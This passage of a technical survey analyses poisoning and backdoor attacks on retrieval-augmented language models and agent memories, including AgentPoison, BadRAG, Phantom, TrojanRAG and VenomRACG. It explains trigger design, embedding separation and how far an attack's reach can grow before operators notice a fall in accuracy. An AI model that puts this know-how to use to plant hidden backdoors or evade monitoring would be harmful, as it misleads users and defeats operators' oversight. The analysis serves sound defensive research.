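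On Natural Questions, AK, one of CorruptRAG's two versions, had an attack success rate of 94% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 95% with GPT-4o-mini, 85% with GPT-4o and 93% with GPT-4 Turbo. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, had a rate between 52% and 69% with the same models. When the researchers added five documents supporting the correct answer and retrieved ten documents instead of five, AK still succeeded on 81% of the target questions, while PoisonedRAG's rate dropped to 14%.

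Zhang and colleagues consider a single document stealthier because it leaves less for a detector to find. It probably also affects fewer clean queries, since one document can enter fewer top-k lists than five similar ones. But they did not test any clean queries, so they have no figure to compare with the 0.3% for PoisonedRAG.

For an attack that aims to make the system answer "What century do we live in?" with "the 19th century", they write that version AS would leave the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" correct. They say they designed version AK to change related answers of this kind too. However, their experiments cover only paraphrases of the target questions, where the two versions performed almost equally on Natural Questions (91% for AS and 90% for AK) and reached 74% and 79% on MS-MARCO. These results don't establish how far the false claim spreads to questions with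 a different meaning.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) repeated the single-document test with models up to GPT-5.5. It compared its own attack, also called DenialRAG, with four earlier ones on three datasets, using 100 target questions per dataset that the unattacked system answered correctly. The table gives the ASR for three of the attacks on Natural Questions.

| Language model | PoisonedRAG, one document | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
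|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% |

Newer models are not consistently safer. CorruptRAG succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 than against the older GPT-4o, and its success rate against GPT-5.5 on HotpotQA was 91%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest this is because CorruptRAG presents the false answer as a recent change. A model can reject a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but that knowledge is less useful for judging whether a fact has changed since then.

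With GPT-4o, the ASR was 44%, against 85% in the original test. Neither paper establishes why, but differences in scoring probably explain only a little of the gap. Zhurekbay and colleagues used substring matching and the CorruptRAG paper used a model as judge, but when the CorruptRAG team compared the two methods on MS-MARCO, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the results for their attack differed by three points. The choice of target questions may matter more, since a model that already answers a question correctly could be harder to mislead. The single-document version of PoisonedRAG also did worse in the 2026 test with GPT-4o, at 33% against 52%, which suggests that the whole set-up was harder for attackers.

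Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test clean queries either, so researchers have updated figures for attack success on newer models but not for harm to ordinary queries. Zou and colleagues' results still give an upper limit on that harm, because the limit does not depend on the language model. With the same retriever, collection and planted documents, the same three of their 1,000 questions would retrieve a planted document whether PaLM 2 or GPT-5.5 wrote the answers. The share of answers affected could differ between models, but it could not exceed 0.3%. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG use different planted documents, so researchers would have to measure the retrieval share again for those attacks.

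Pereira and colleagues come close to measuring m / n, the share of clean queries that retrieve a planted document. In their attack, five documents each contain a weak hint of a false claim, and the language model may adopt the claim if it receives several of them together. Their Poison@k metric records whether a planted document appears among the top k results, which is what the bound requires. But they generated planted documents for each of their evaluation questions, so the metric covers only attacked questions. Applying it to clean queries would give m / n. This would be particularly useful for their attack because a larger k makes the attack more effective but also increases the number of clean queries that retrieve a planted document.

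### The cost of reach

The bound limits the harm to clean queries. A similar calculation gives the harm to the service as a whole, target queries included. Let r be the attack's reach, meaning the share of all queries that it affects. Let a be the accuracy on those queries before the attack, b the accuracy on them under attack, and c the accuracy on all other queries, which does not change. Then

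accuracy before = r × a + (1 − r) × c

accuracy after = r × b + (1 − r) × c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

overall loss = r × (a − b)

Suppose accuracy on the affected queries falls from 80% to 3%. This is about what an ASR of 97% implies, if an answer cannot be both the attacker's and correct. The overall loss then depends only on the reach:

| Reach | Calculation | Overall loss of accuracy |
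|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 × 77 | 0.077 points |
| 1% | 0.01 × 77 | 0.77 points |
| 10% | 0.1 × 77 | 7.7 points |
| 50% | 0.5 × 77 | 38.5 points |

An attack with a reach of 0.1% would barely change overall accuracy, even though it ruins nearly every answer it touches. An equally severe attack with a reach of 50% would cut accuracy from 80% to about 41%, assuming the other queries started with the same accuracy, and few operators would overlook that. If an operator reacts only when accuracy falls by at least one point, an attack this severe can affect up to about 1.3% of queries before the operator reacts.

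If a service answers ten million questions a day, even a reach of 0.1% means 10,000 affected questions and 7,700 additional wrong answers daily. The formula has to use the share of actual traffic, which may be very different from the share of questions in a dataset. A benchmark usually counts each question once, but thousands of users may ask about the same company on the day it reports its results. An attacker who targets one popular question could therefore have a greater reach than one who targets a hundred obscure ones.

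The loss also depends on a − b, which an attacker can keep small by choosing questions that the system already answers badly. If accuracy on those questions is 20%, a reach of 10% lowers overall accuracy by at most two points. The system may then give one consistent false answer where it used to make various mistakes, and accuracy would barely change.

### Attacks on many questions

Attackers who want to affect most questions need a large r, so they can limit the overall loss only by keeping a − b small. In the clearest case, 50 meaningless passages that Zhong and colleagues built in 2023 misled the retriever on more than 94% of questions in some collections. With a reach that high, the retrieval bound allows clean accuracy to fall by almost any amount.

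How much accuracy would fall depends on what the language model does with these passages. Zou and colleagues used the method as a comparison and aimed it at individual target questions. The retriever found 99% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, so they took up nearly all of the top five, but the ASR was only 1%. Accuracy could still have fallen severely, because the strings had displaced almost all the useful documents and the language model had instructions to say it didn't know if it could not find the answer in the documents.

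The loss would be smaller if only one of the five documents were meaningless and the other four still supported the right answer. Suppose the attack reaches 94% of questions and, as a hypothetical, accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 70%. Overall accuracy would then drop by 9.4 points. If accuracy on those questions fell to 20% instead, the overall drop would be 56.4 points. Even the smaller drop would be hard to miss on an ordinary benchmark, and meaningless text is also an obvious target for a perplexity filter.

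*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as "query-agnostic" because the attacker does not know what users will ask, whereas PoisonedRAG's attacker knows the wording of the target question. MIRAGE's attacker plants a single document meant to work for many different phrasings. The attack is still narrow, because it targets either one fact, such as the result of an election, or all the main facts in one source document, such as a medical guideline.

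MIRAGE's reach therefore depends on what share of the questions concern that fact or document. Suppose that 0.2% of the questions to a news service concern the election result, and that accuracy on them falls from 80% to 3%. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.15 percentage points, which could go unnoticed. If 5% of the questions to a hospital's system depend on the poisoned guideline, the same drop on those questions lowers overall accuracy by 3.9 points, which could be fairly conspicuous.

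Chen and colleagues also mention that if an attacker tries to make one document match too many different questions, its match with each can weaken and the text becomes less natural. A single embedding cannot lie close to every question at once. A fluent document on one subject is therefore unlikely to affect nearly as many questions as Zhong and colleagues' passages. An attacker could plant many such documents, but then both the number of questions affected and the loss of accuracy would grow with the number of subjects.

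Attackers use triggers to avoid this difficulty.

### Attacks that block answers

Some attackers want the system to give no answer. Pereira and colleagues call these jamming attacks: planted "blocker" documents cause the system to abstain or fail on a target query. Chen and colleagues class them as denial of service, the usual term for attacks that make a system unavailable, and note that the attacker builds the documents for particular queries. The retrieval bound still applies, because a blocker document has no effect on a query unless it ranks in the top k.

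In the reach formula, b is zero if the system refuses every affected query. With an accuracy of 80% before the attack, a reach of 0.1% then lowers accuracy by 0.08 points and a reach of 50% lowers it by 40 points. False answers cause almost the same losses (0.077 and 38.5 points), so one cannot tell the two kinds of attack apart from accuracy alone. Pereira and colleagues distinguish them by reporting the share of refusals separately from the shares of correct answers and of answers the attacker wanted.

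Refusals are easier to notice than false answers, for two reasons. A user who receives a plausible falsehood may believe it, but a user who receives no answer knows at once that the system has failed. An operator can also count refusals without knowing the correct answers, and can do so for all traffic instead of a test set. If the system normally refuses 5% of questions and an attack makes it refuse every query within a reach of 1%, the refusal rate rises to 5.95%, provided that the affected queries were typical to begin with:

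5% + 1% × (100% − 5%) = 5.95%

The refusal rate therefore rises by 0.95 points, while accuracy falls by 0.8. The rise is larger because it includes questions that the system used to answer wrongly, and refusing those does not reduce accuracy. Whether the operator notices depends on how much the refusal rate varies from day to day. If the attacker blocks a single question that few people ask, the change will be too small to distinguish from that variation, although anyone who asks the question will be refused every time.

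## How triggers separate attacked queries from ordinary ones

A trigger lets an attacker affect many different queries with very little loss of overall accuracy. That loss is the attack's reach, r (the share of queries it affects), times the fall in accuracy on those queries. An attack that works on almost any question without a trigger affects almost every question, so its r is close to 1. Adding a trigger reduces r to the share of questions that contain it.

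Suppose one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, and accuracy on such queries falls from 80% to 3%. Overall accuracy then drops by 0.0001 × 77, or less than 0.01 percentage points, even though the attack would have worked just as well on any other query if it had contained the trigger. On a benchmark whose questions never contain the trigger, this drop is zero.

This calculation assumes that queries without the trigger don't retrieve the planted documents. The retrieval bound still applies when an attacker only adds documents to the collection, so clean accuracy can change only to the extent that queries without the trigger do retrieve them. The attacker therefore has to ensure that a question retrieves the planted documents only when it contains the trigger.

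### AgentPoison's two goals

AgentPoison, the 2024 attack on agents' memories, has a separate goal for each case. Let q be an ordinary request and q + t the same request with the trigger added. Chen and colleagues define an attacker who tries to maximise both

P(the agent's action on q + t is the target action)

P(the agent's action on q is the correct action)

Both probabilities refer to the same mix of requests and the same poisoned memory. Chen and colleagues describe the second goal as leaving the outputs for clean requests unaffected, but the formula rewards correct actions rather than unchanged ones.

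The agent encodes new and stored requests with the same encoder and compares them by cosine similarity. A poisoned entry contains an ordinary request with the trigger added, so it shares the trigger with new requests that contain it, but not with clean ones. The effect of this overlap depends on how far the trigger moves a request's embedding.

Chen and colleagues found the two probabilities too difficult to maximise directly, because the trigger affects both what the agent retrieves and what the language model then does. They replaced the retrieval part of the problem with two conditions on where the embeddings lie.

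### A separate region for triggered requests

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so an invented two-dimensional example can show how these conditions work. Suppose clean requests and clean memory entries point in directions between 0° and 60°, and every clean request has several clean entries within 3° of it. Poisoned entries and requests containing the trigger all point in directions between 118° and 122°.

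A clean request at 50° is at least 68° from every poisoned entry and never retrieves one. A triggered request is at most 4° from every poisoned entry and at least 58° from every clean one, so it retrieves the poisoned entries first. If there are enough to fill the top k, it retrieves nothing else.

AgentPoison's uniqueness term rewards a large average distance between triggered requests and the centres of the clusters of clean entries. Without this term, the triggered requests would still form a tight group, but it might lie close to 30°. Clean requests there would then retrieve poisoned entries, and triggered requests would retrieve some clean ones.

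The compactness term rewards a small average distance between triggered requests and their mean. Without it, triggered requests might range from 70° to 170°. One at 75° would be 15° from the nearest clean entry but 45° from a poisoned entry at 120°, so the attack would fail on it. Clean requests would be affected less, because they would still have clean entries within 3°.

The coherence term favors triggers that a small language model rates as probable in the context of the request, so that a triggered request doesn't look garbled. Another condition requires the agent's language model to output the target action when given the poisoned examples.

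Uniqueness measures the average distance between triggered requests and the clusters of clean entries, so a large value does not guarantee separation from every cluster. Triggered requests could be far from 19 of 20 clusters but close to the last one. Clean requests belonging to that cluster would then retrieve poisoned entries, and average clean accuracy could still be high if few test requests belonged to it.

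### What AgentPoison achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents:

| Agent | Entries in memory | Poisoned entries added | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 past situations | 20 | 250 |
| Question answering (StrategyQA) | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | 229 |
| Health records | 700 past requests | 2 | 100 |

StrategyQA is a set of questions that need several steps of commonsense reasoning. The health-records agent had only four stored requests at first, but almost every attack worked against a memory that small, so the researchers enlarged it. They state that poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of each memory, but two out of 700 is nearly 0.3%.

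Each agent ran with two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3) and two types of retriever (one trained to tell matching texts from non-matching ones, the other trained together with a language model), giving 12 combinations. On average, every retrieved example was poisoned for 81.2% of triggered requests, and 62.6% of triggered requests led to the attacker's intended final effect. The paper reports an average clean-accuracy loss of 0.74%, but its results table gives that figure only if gains are counted as zero. The largest single loss was four points.

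The language models are now old, so the rates for actions and final effects are mainly of historical interest. Retrieval success depended much less on the model. For the health-records agent, retrieval succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time in all four combinations, but the share of successful retrievals that led to the target action was above 90% with GPT-3.5 and below 22% with Llama 3.

Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with the corpus-poisoning method of Zhong and colleagues (CPA), which originally had no trigger. CPA reduced clean accuracy in all 12 combinations, by about six points on average. In one combination for the driving agent, CPA lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 86.8%, while AgentPoison lowered it to 91.1%.

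The comparison is better evidence for the value of separating attacked requests from clean ones than for the value of a trigger alone. The paper lists a trigger for CPA as well, but Chen and colleagues kept CPA's original objective, which does nothing to keep the planted entries away from clean requests.

An attack can leave ordinary users unharmed because its planted entries rarely reach anyone, so a small clean loss does not prove that the trigger separates attacked queries from ordinary ones. GCG, a method developed to make language models produce forbidden output, left the driving agent's clean accuracy at 91.0%, but only 18.5% of triggered requests retrieved nothing but poisoned examples.

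### Which part protects clean requests

Chen and colleagues then removed one term at a time from AgentPoison's objective, using GPT-3.5 and the retriever trained on matching and non-matching texts. In the table, "retrieval" is the share of triggered requests for which every retrieved example was poisoned, and "clean" is clean accuracy.

| Version | Driving: retrieval | Driving: clean | StrategyQA: retrieval | StrategyQA: clean | Health records: retrieval | Health records: clean |
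|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 91.6% | – | 66.7% | – | 73.0% |
| Full AgentPoison | 80.0% | 91.1% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 98.9% | 72.9% |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4% | 87.8% | 25.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Without compactness | 63.0% | 90.1% | 38.6% | 62.8% | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| Without coherence | 83.5% | 91.5% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 95.4% | 77.0% |

Removing uniqueness lowers clean accuracy more than removing compactness does, although the paper says clean accuracy is more sensitive to compactness. Compared with the full attack, clean accuracy on the three agents falls by 3.3, 8.6 and 7.3 points without uniqueness, and by 1.0, 2.9 and 0.4 points without compactness. This fits the geometric account, in which a tight group of triggered requests still harms clean ones if it lies among them.

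Uniqueness also makes AgentPoison's attack more successful. Without it, retrieval success on StrategyQA falls from 65.5% to 25.5%. In *BadNets*, a stronger backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images. AgentPoison's attacker doesn't face that trade-off over uniqueness, because keeping triggered and clean requests apart both strengthens the attack and helps preserve performance on clean requests.

Removing the coherence term slightly raises clean accuracy on all three agents and improves retrieval on two of them. But it also raises the average perplexity of triggered driving requests from 14.8 to 36.6. The term helps triggered requests look normal, a form of stealth that clean accuracy does not measure.

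The trigger's region also extends beyond one exact phrase. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the trigger in new requests without changing the poisoned entries, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 66.0% on the driving agent and from 98.9% to 85.1% on the health-records agent. This tolerance may help an attacker, but it also means that an ordinary request could activate the backdoor without containing the trigger's exact words. A random sample of clean requests would seldom include one close enough to do so.

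### Ordinary words as triggers

An unusual trigger only works if someone puts it into the query. Two other attacks from 2024 avoid this problem by using words that people already type, such as the name of a company or a politician. The attacker chooses such a word and fits a planted document to the queries that contain it, whereas AgentPoison's attacker searches for a trigger that moves queries into an empty region of the embedding space.

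Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, describe when this is possible. Let E(q) be the embedding of a query, v the embedding of the planted document, and s(q) the score of the lowest-ranked document that the query would otherwise retrieve. The attack separates the queries perfectly if

E(q) · v > s(q) for every query with the trigger

E(q) · v < s(q) for every query without it

If s(q) is about the same for all queries, the two conditions describe a flat boundary in the embedding space, with triggered queries on one side and clean queries on the other. Only some words shift a query's embedding enough for such a boundary to exist, and the attacker cannot change which words do so without changing the retriever.

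Chaudhari and colleagues tested 198 words from real search queries as triggers. They called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once, and about half of the words qualified. For each word, they also compared 50 queries that contained it with 50 that didn't. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word. This is unsurprising because a flat boundary in a space with hundreds of dimensions can usually split 100 points into any two groups. The classifier's accuracy therefore didn't distinguish viable words from the rest. The distance between the two groups' averages predicted viability better, especially when it was very large or very small.

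The main experiments added a single planted document to more than eight million MS MARCO passages and used Contriever as the retriever. For six brand and celebrity names, the document missed the top five results on 0% to 10.7% of queries containing the name, based on 25 queries per name in each of three runs. These figures depend heavily on the retriever. With DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, the document missed the top five on 29.3% to 62% of queries for three of the names.

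The attack's effect on answers varied with its aim. When it aimed to produce a hostile opinion about the named company, product or person, it succeeded on 80% to 96% of queries across four small language models, none of which gave such an answer without the attack. When it aimed to produce a refusal, the systems refused 66.7% to 100% of queries, but they already refused 6.7% to 57.3% without the attack. In the weakest case, the attack raised refusals only from 57.3% to 66.7%. GPT-4 refused 10.7% to 25.3% of queries under attack, although the planted document entered the top five as often as before.

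The two main measures in *Phantom*, retrieval failure and attack success, cover only queries that contain the trigger. For queries without it, Chaudhari and colleagues give an example from ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from a user's own files. With a planted document among some 50,000 emails, the application behaved as expected when the trigger was absent. This example shows that a trigger can separate attacked queries from ordinary ones, but not how often that separation fails.

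In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often planted passages entered the results for triggered queries. Their trigger can be a whole topic, represented by a set of related words. Queries containing different words from the set do not all have similar embeddings, so one planted passage can't match them all. They therefore wrote passages for groups of words with similar effects. Ten such passages entered the results for 98.2% of triggered queries, compared with 71.5% for 200 passages written without this grouping.

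They then counted the queries that retrieved at least one planted passage, with and without the trigger. The results for Natural Questions were:

| Retriever | Queries | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | With trigger | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Contriever | Without trigger | 0.21% | 0.43% | 1.92% |
| DPR | With trigger | 13.9% | 16.9% | 35.6% |
| DPR | Without trigger | 0% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
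| ANCE | With trigger | 61.6% | 74.9% | 85.5% |
| ANCE | Without trigger | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.57% |

The rates without the trigger equal m / n in the retrieval bound. With Contriever, the attack can change clean accuracy by at most 0.43 points if the language model reads ten passages and 1.92 points if it reads 50. Xue and colleagues write that only triggered queries retrieve the planted passages. That claim is nearly true at ten passages but less so at 50.

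GPT-4 answered 92.6% of clean Natural Questions queries correctly. With triggered queries, it answered 19.1% correctly and refused to answer 74.6%. The table has no separate row for a system without planted passages, so the 92.6% shows that accuracy on clean queries was good but not whether the attack changed it. The bound from the retrieval figures fills this gap by showing that the attack could have changed that accuracy very little.

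The choice of clean queries also affects the measured rate. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a question about one politician's immigration policy activates the attack, but the same question about a rival does not. Questions this close to the trigger are the hardest to keep separate, and a general collection such as Natural Questions presumably contains few of them. A system used mainly for political news might have a much higher rate than 0.43%.

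An attacker who uses an ordinary word as the trigger also loses some control over how many questions the attack affects. If 0.5% of a service's questions mention the politician, a fall in accuracy from 92.6% to 19.1% on those questions lowers overall accuracy by 0.37 points. If the share rises to 10% during an election campaign, overall accuracy falls by 7.35 points, and an operator would probably notice. An ordinary benchmark can also contain the trigger by chance. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies a compromised retriever, found that unmodified questions containing the trigger word can activate the backdoor.

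In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, both attacks succeeded far more often with the dot product than with cosine similarity. The two conditions in *Phantom* may also explain this difference, because a document that meets them under one scoring rule may not meet them under the other.

### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison's attacker writes entries directly into the agent's memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, consider this unrealistic for agents that decide for themselves what to remember. Their attacker can only talk to the agent or place text where the agent will read it. The memory system then extracts what seems important and rewrites it, which may remove the trigger or separate it from the harmful content.

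Their attack therefore needs a trigger that survives rewriting, and they make it resemble a name because language models tend to copy names unchanged. Much as in AgentPoison, one term draws texts containing the trigger into a tight cluster, and another keeps this cluster away from ordinary texts. But Wang and colleagues set a stricter goal for clean queries, which should not retrieve the poisoned memory at all, whereas AgentPoison's formula requires only that the agent still act correctly.

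They report success rates of up to 95% and state that the attack maintains accuracy on benign queries. They also describe ways to supply the trigger without relying on the user to type it. The attacker can hide it in a web page or email that the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose it to suit the user's habits. The attack's reach then depends partly on how often people ask the agent to read the attacker's material.

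An agent's memory also changes after the attack, which the retrieval bound does not account for. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this with harmful instructions that need no trigger. They placed an instruction in a tool's output at one point in a long series of tasks, then tracked it through five memory systems. They measured how often the agent did what the attacker wanted on later tasks, and what share of all tasks it completed correctly.

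All five systems were susceptible to some degree. Yang and colleagues distinguish cases in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry from cases in which the instruction has spread to entries the agent wrote or revised later. This spread could undermine the separation a trigger provides. If an agent carries out a triggered request and stores a summary of what it did, the summary may omit the trigger and end up close to clean entries. Later requests without the trigger could then retrieve it, and a test of clean requests run straight after the poisoning would come too early to detect this.

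## How compromised retrievers and language models are trained to keep ordinary performance

Planted documents do not affect most clean queries because the retriever scores every other document as before. Changing the retriever's weights can alter those scores. A changed question encoder can move the embedding of every question, and a changed document encoder can move the embedding of every document when the operator builds the index. A clean query's top k may then change even if the collection contains no planted documents.

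Suppose a retriever scores two documents 0.80 and 0.79 for a clean query. A shift of 0.02 in either score can reverse their order, and if the cut-off falls between them, the language model receives a different document. The general form of the retrieval bound still holds, but the share of clean queries whose context changes could now be close to 100%. If the attacker tampers with the language model, the bound no longer limits the damage, because the model can give a different answer from the same documents. In both cases the attacker has to train the compromised component to keep its ordinary performance on clean queries.

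### Two losses in one objective

Attackers usually start from a working model and fine-tune it on clean and triggered examples together. In general form, they try to minimise

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ × L_trigger(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L_clean is the average loss, or penalty, on clean pairs. For a retriever, each clean pair is a question and a document that answers it. L_trigger is the average loss on triggered pairs, which match a question containing the trigger with the document the attacker wants. The factor λ sets how much the triggered pairs count.

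Retrievers commonly use the same loss for both kinds of pair:

loss(q, d⁺) = −ln [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

The desired document is d⁺, s is the similarity score, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The sum covers d⁺ and the documents competing with it during training. The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the score of d⁺ rises relative to the others. The loss is about 0.11 when the fraction is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

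An invented example shows what the weight does. The table compares three retrievers that training might produce.

| Retriever | Clean loss | Triggered loss | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 5,000.20 |
| Backdoored | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 100.25 |
| Always returns the attacker's document | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 55.00 |

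With λ = 0, triggered pairs don't count, so the training is ordinary fine-tuning and the retriever without a backdoor has the lowest total. With λ = 1,000, the lowest total belongs to a retriever that returns the attacker's document for every question, which would fail the simplest quality test. Clean pairs then count for too little to stop the model from treating questions with and without the trigger alike.

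Any weight between about 0.01 and 95 favours the backdoored retriever in this example. Real losses would give a different range, but we can generally expect some workable range because the two terms apply to different questions, which the model can tell apart by the trigger. The terms still conflict to some degree because the same model parameters serve both.

Attackers can also set the balance by choosing what share of the training examples contains the trigger. If that share is p and all examples count equally, the effect is the same as using a weight of λ = p/(1 − p). A share of 9% corresponds to a weight of about 0.1, and a share of 40% to about 0.67.

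The clean term preserves performance only on the kinds of question in the attacker's clean data. If those contain no legal questions, for instance, training could damage retrieval for a law firm without raising L_clean. A test using the same kinds of question as the training would also miss the damage.

### TrojanRAG's mixed results on clean questions

The 2024 attack TrojanRAG has this structure, with one clean term and a separate triggered term for each trigger:

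R(θ) = R_clean(θ) + Σ R_trigger,i(θ)

The terms have no separate weights, so the number of triggered examples determines the balance between them. In the six tasks described below, triggered questions made up 1.9% to 6.2% of the training questions.

Cheng and colleagues accepted that changing the weights would do some harm to clean queries, and tried to limit the interference between the terms. They gave different triggers to different types of question, such as "who" and "where" questions, and tied each trigger to a single false answer. They also offered a proof that training can satisfy all the terms at once, but it assumes that every loss is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley), and the losses of neural networks generally are not. Their plots of the embeddings are more persuasive, and show triggered questions forming clusters away from the clean ones, much as in AgentPoison, except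 that here the attacker moves the questions by changing the encoder.

They present retrieval performance on clean queries in charts and conclude that the backdoor leaves it intact. For answers, they give figures from four language models of about seven billion parameters each, all now old, with responses scored by substring matching. When queries contained the attacker's own rare triggers, between 64% and nearly 100% of responses contained the false answer.

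On clean questions, performance fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points across all 48 combinations of language model, dataset and trigger type. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 11.3 points to a gain of 7.4. The table shows some of them, in percentage points. "Rare" means the attacker's own triggers, and "everyday" means phrases that ordinary users might type.

| Dataset and trigger type | Vicuna | Llama 2 | ChatGLM | Gemma |
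|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, rare | −2.7 | −4.0 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| WebQuestions, everyday | −2.1 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| HotpotQA, everyday | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews), rare | +0.1 | −0.6 | −11.3 | +7.4 |

The small average conceals both gains and losses. In each of the top two rows, accuracy fell with all four language models. The four presumably shared one compromised retriever, so the most likely cause is that it retrieved slightly worse texts for those questions than the clean one did. Other retrievers trained this way might not do the same, since all four results depend on a single round of training. In the last row, by contrast, the size and direction of the change depended on which language model used the retrieved texts, so a test with only one model could have made the same retriever look harmful or beneficial.

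Cheng and colleagues claim that TrojanRAG performs about as well as a clean system, and better on some tasks, and they credit the joint training. The short structured facts they added to the collection could also have helped. They added facts about each question, clean or triggered, and found that these improved retrieval for both kinds. If the clean system lacked such facts, the comparison mixes any harm from the backdoor with an unrelated benefit.

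### A code retriever that seems to improve

A larger gain appears in work on code generation, where a system retrieves existing code to help a language model write new code. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called VenomRACG. When a programmer's request contains a common word, the compromised retriever favours code containing a particular rare token. The attacker puts this token into ten insecure snippets and adds them to a collection of about 22,000.

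Li and colleagues measured ordinary retrieval by mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/n) × Σ (1 / rankᵢ)

Here n is the number of queries and rankᵢ is the position of the correct snippet for the i-th query. If the correct snippets for three queries rank first, second and tenth, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. The measure responds most to changes at the top of the list. A query's score drops by 0.5 when its correct snippet falls from first to second place, but by only 0.05 when it falls from tenth to twentieth.

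A retriever trained without the attack had an MRR of 0.614. The main compromised versions, one for each of three common words, scored 0.657, 0.659 and 0.669 on queries without the word. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack slightly helped these queries by teaching the retriever to distinguish them more clearly from queries with the word.

Both versions started from a model called CodeBERT, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline on clean pairs from the same dataset, so extra training is not an obvious explanation for the results. The attack also adds no training pairs. It replaces existing ones with copies in which the rare token takes the place of a name in the code. These altered pairs still match a request with essentially the right code, so the model can still learn ordinary retrieval from them, which may be one reason the harm is small. The length of training could still differ,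 since the researchers trained for up to six epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that did best on validation data.

Other results in the same work count against the clearer-boundary explanation, under which a weaker backdoor should bring less improvement. Li and colleagues also trained six retrievers with two older attacks, DeadCode and BadCode, which built a much weaker link between the word and the planted code. Five of the six also scored above 0.614. In another experiment, putting the rare token in a less disruptive place in the training code cut the share of attacked queries with a planted snippet in the top ten from 64% to 28%, but MRR was 0.666, slightly higher than the full attack's 0.657.

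The choice of queries may explain part of the rise. The compromised retrievers' scores exclude queries containing the attacked word, and Li and colleagues do not specify which queries the baseline's score covers. Excluding these queries raises the average if they are harder than the rest, but this cannot explain the whole rise to 0.669. The attacked word in that case appears in 8% of queries. Even if the correct snippet had ranked last for all of them, excluding them would raise an average of 0.614 to only 0.667.

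The remaining possibility is that the clean retriever performed poorly because of chance or its training settings. Researchers could check this by training several clean and several compromised retrievers with the same settings but different random starting points, then testing them all on the same queries. Until then, the result is weak evidence that the attack improves retrieval. It is also not conclusive evidence that the attack does no harm, because a better-trained clean retriever might have scored above 0.669. Backdoor training can reduce ordinary performance, as it did for the sixth retriever trained with an older attack, which scored 0.543.

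Ordinary programmers write the queries that are excluded from the score for ordinary performance, and each of the three words appears in 6% to 8% of queries. For the excluded queries, a planted snippet entered the top five 37% to 51% of the time. An automated judge found vulnerabilities in 29% to 41% of the code that GPT-4o then wrote, compared with 18% without an attack. The score therefore doesn't reflect the less secure code that programmers get when they happen to use one of the words.

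### Words that users happen to type

*Backdoor in the Loop* measures this kind of harm directly in agentic search, where a language model searches several times, reads what it finds and decides whether to search again. The retriever receives the user's question along with each new search query, so a trigger in the question is present in every round. The attacker supplies only the retriever and plants nothing in the collection, so an operator could check every document and find nothing wrong.

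In the main attack, the retriever learns to return irrelevant passages when the trigger appears. The researchers trained versions with three triggers and two underlying retrievers, E5 and Contriever, using 27,500 clean and 2,752 triggered examples. They tested each version on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and scored the answers by token F1.

Clean F1 rose by at most 1.92 points and fell by at most 1.52 points. Inserting the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points compared with clean questions on the same retriever.

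Extra training is a more plausible explanation for the gains here than in VenomRACG. The researchers trained Contriever on clean data for one epoch before adding the backdoor, and the backdoor training included two more passes through the clean examples. They also trained a compromised E5 retriever for five epochs on clean data alone, which raised its clean F1 on HotpotQA by 1.5 points. Clean training can thus change the score by about as much as the backdoor appears to. A fairer baseline would have received the same amount of clean training as the compromised retriever.

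One of the triggers was an ordinary English word. The researchers collected 90 unmodified questions that already contained it and compared the original and compromised retrievers on them. For the retrievers trained with this word, the table gives F1 scores as original → compromised.

| Dataset and retriever | Questions without the word | Questions with the word inserted | Questions that already contained it |
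|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 → 54.0 | 25.6 after | 56.4 → 21.7 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 → 51.1 | 26.6 after | 55.8 → 24.9 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 46.7 after | 82.5 → 66.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 → 70.0 | 46.8 after | 81.1 → 67.2 |

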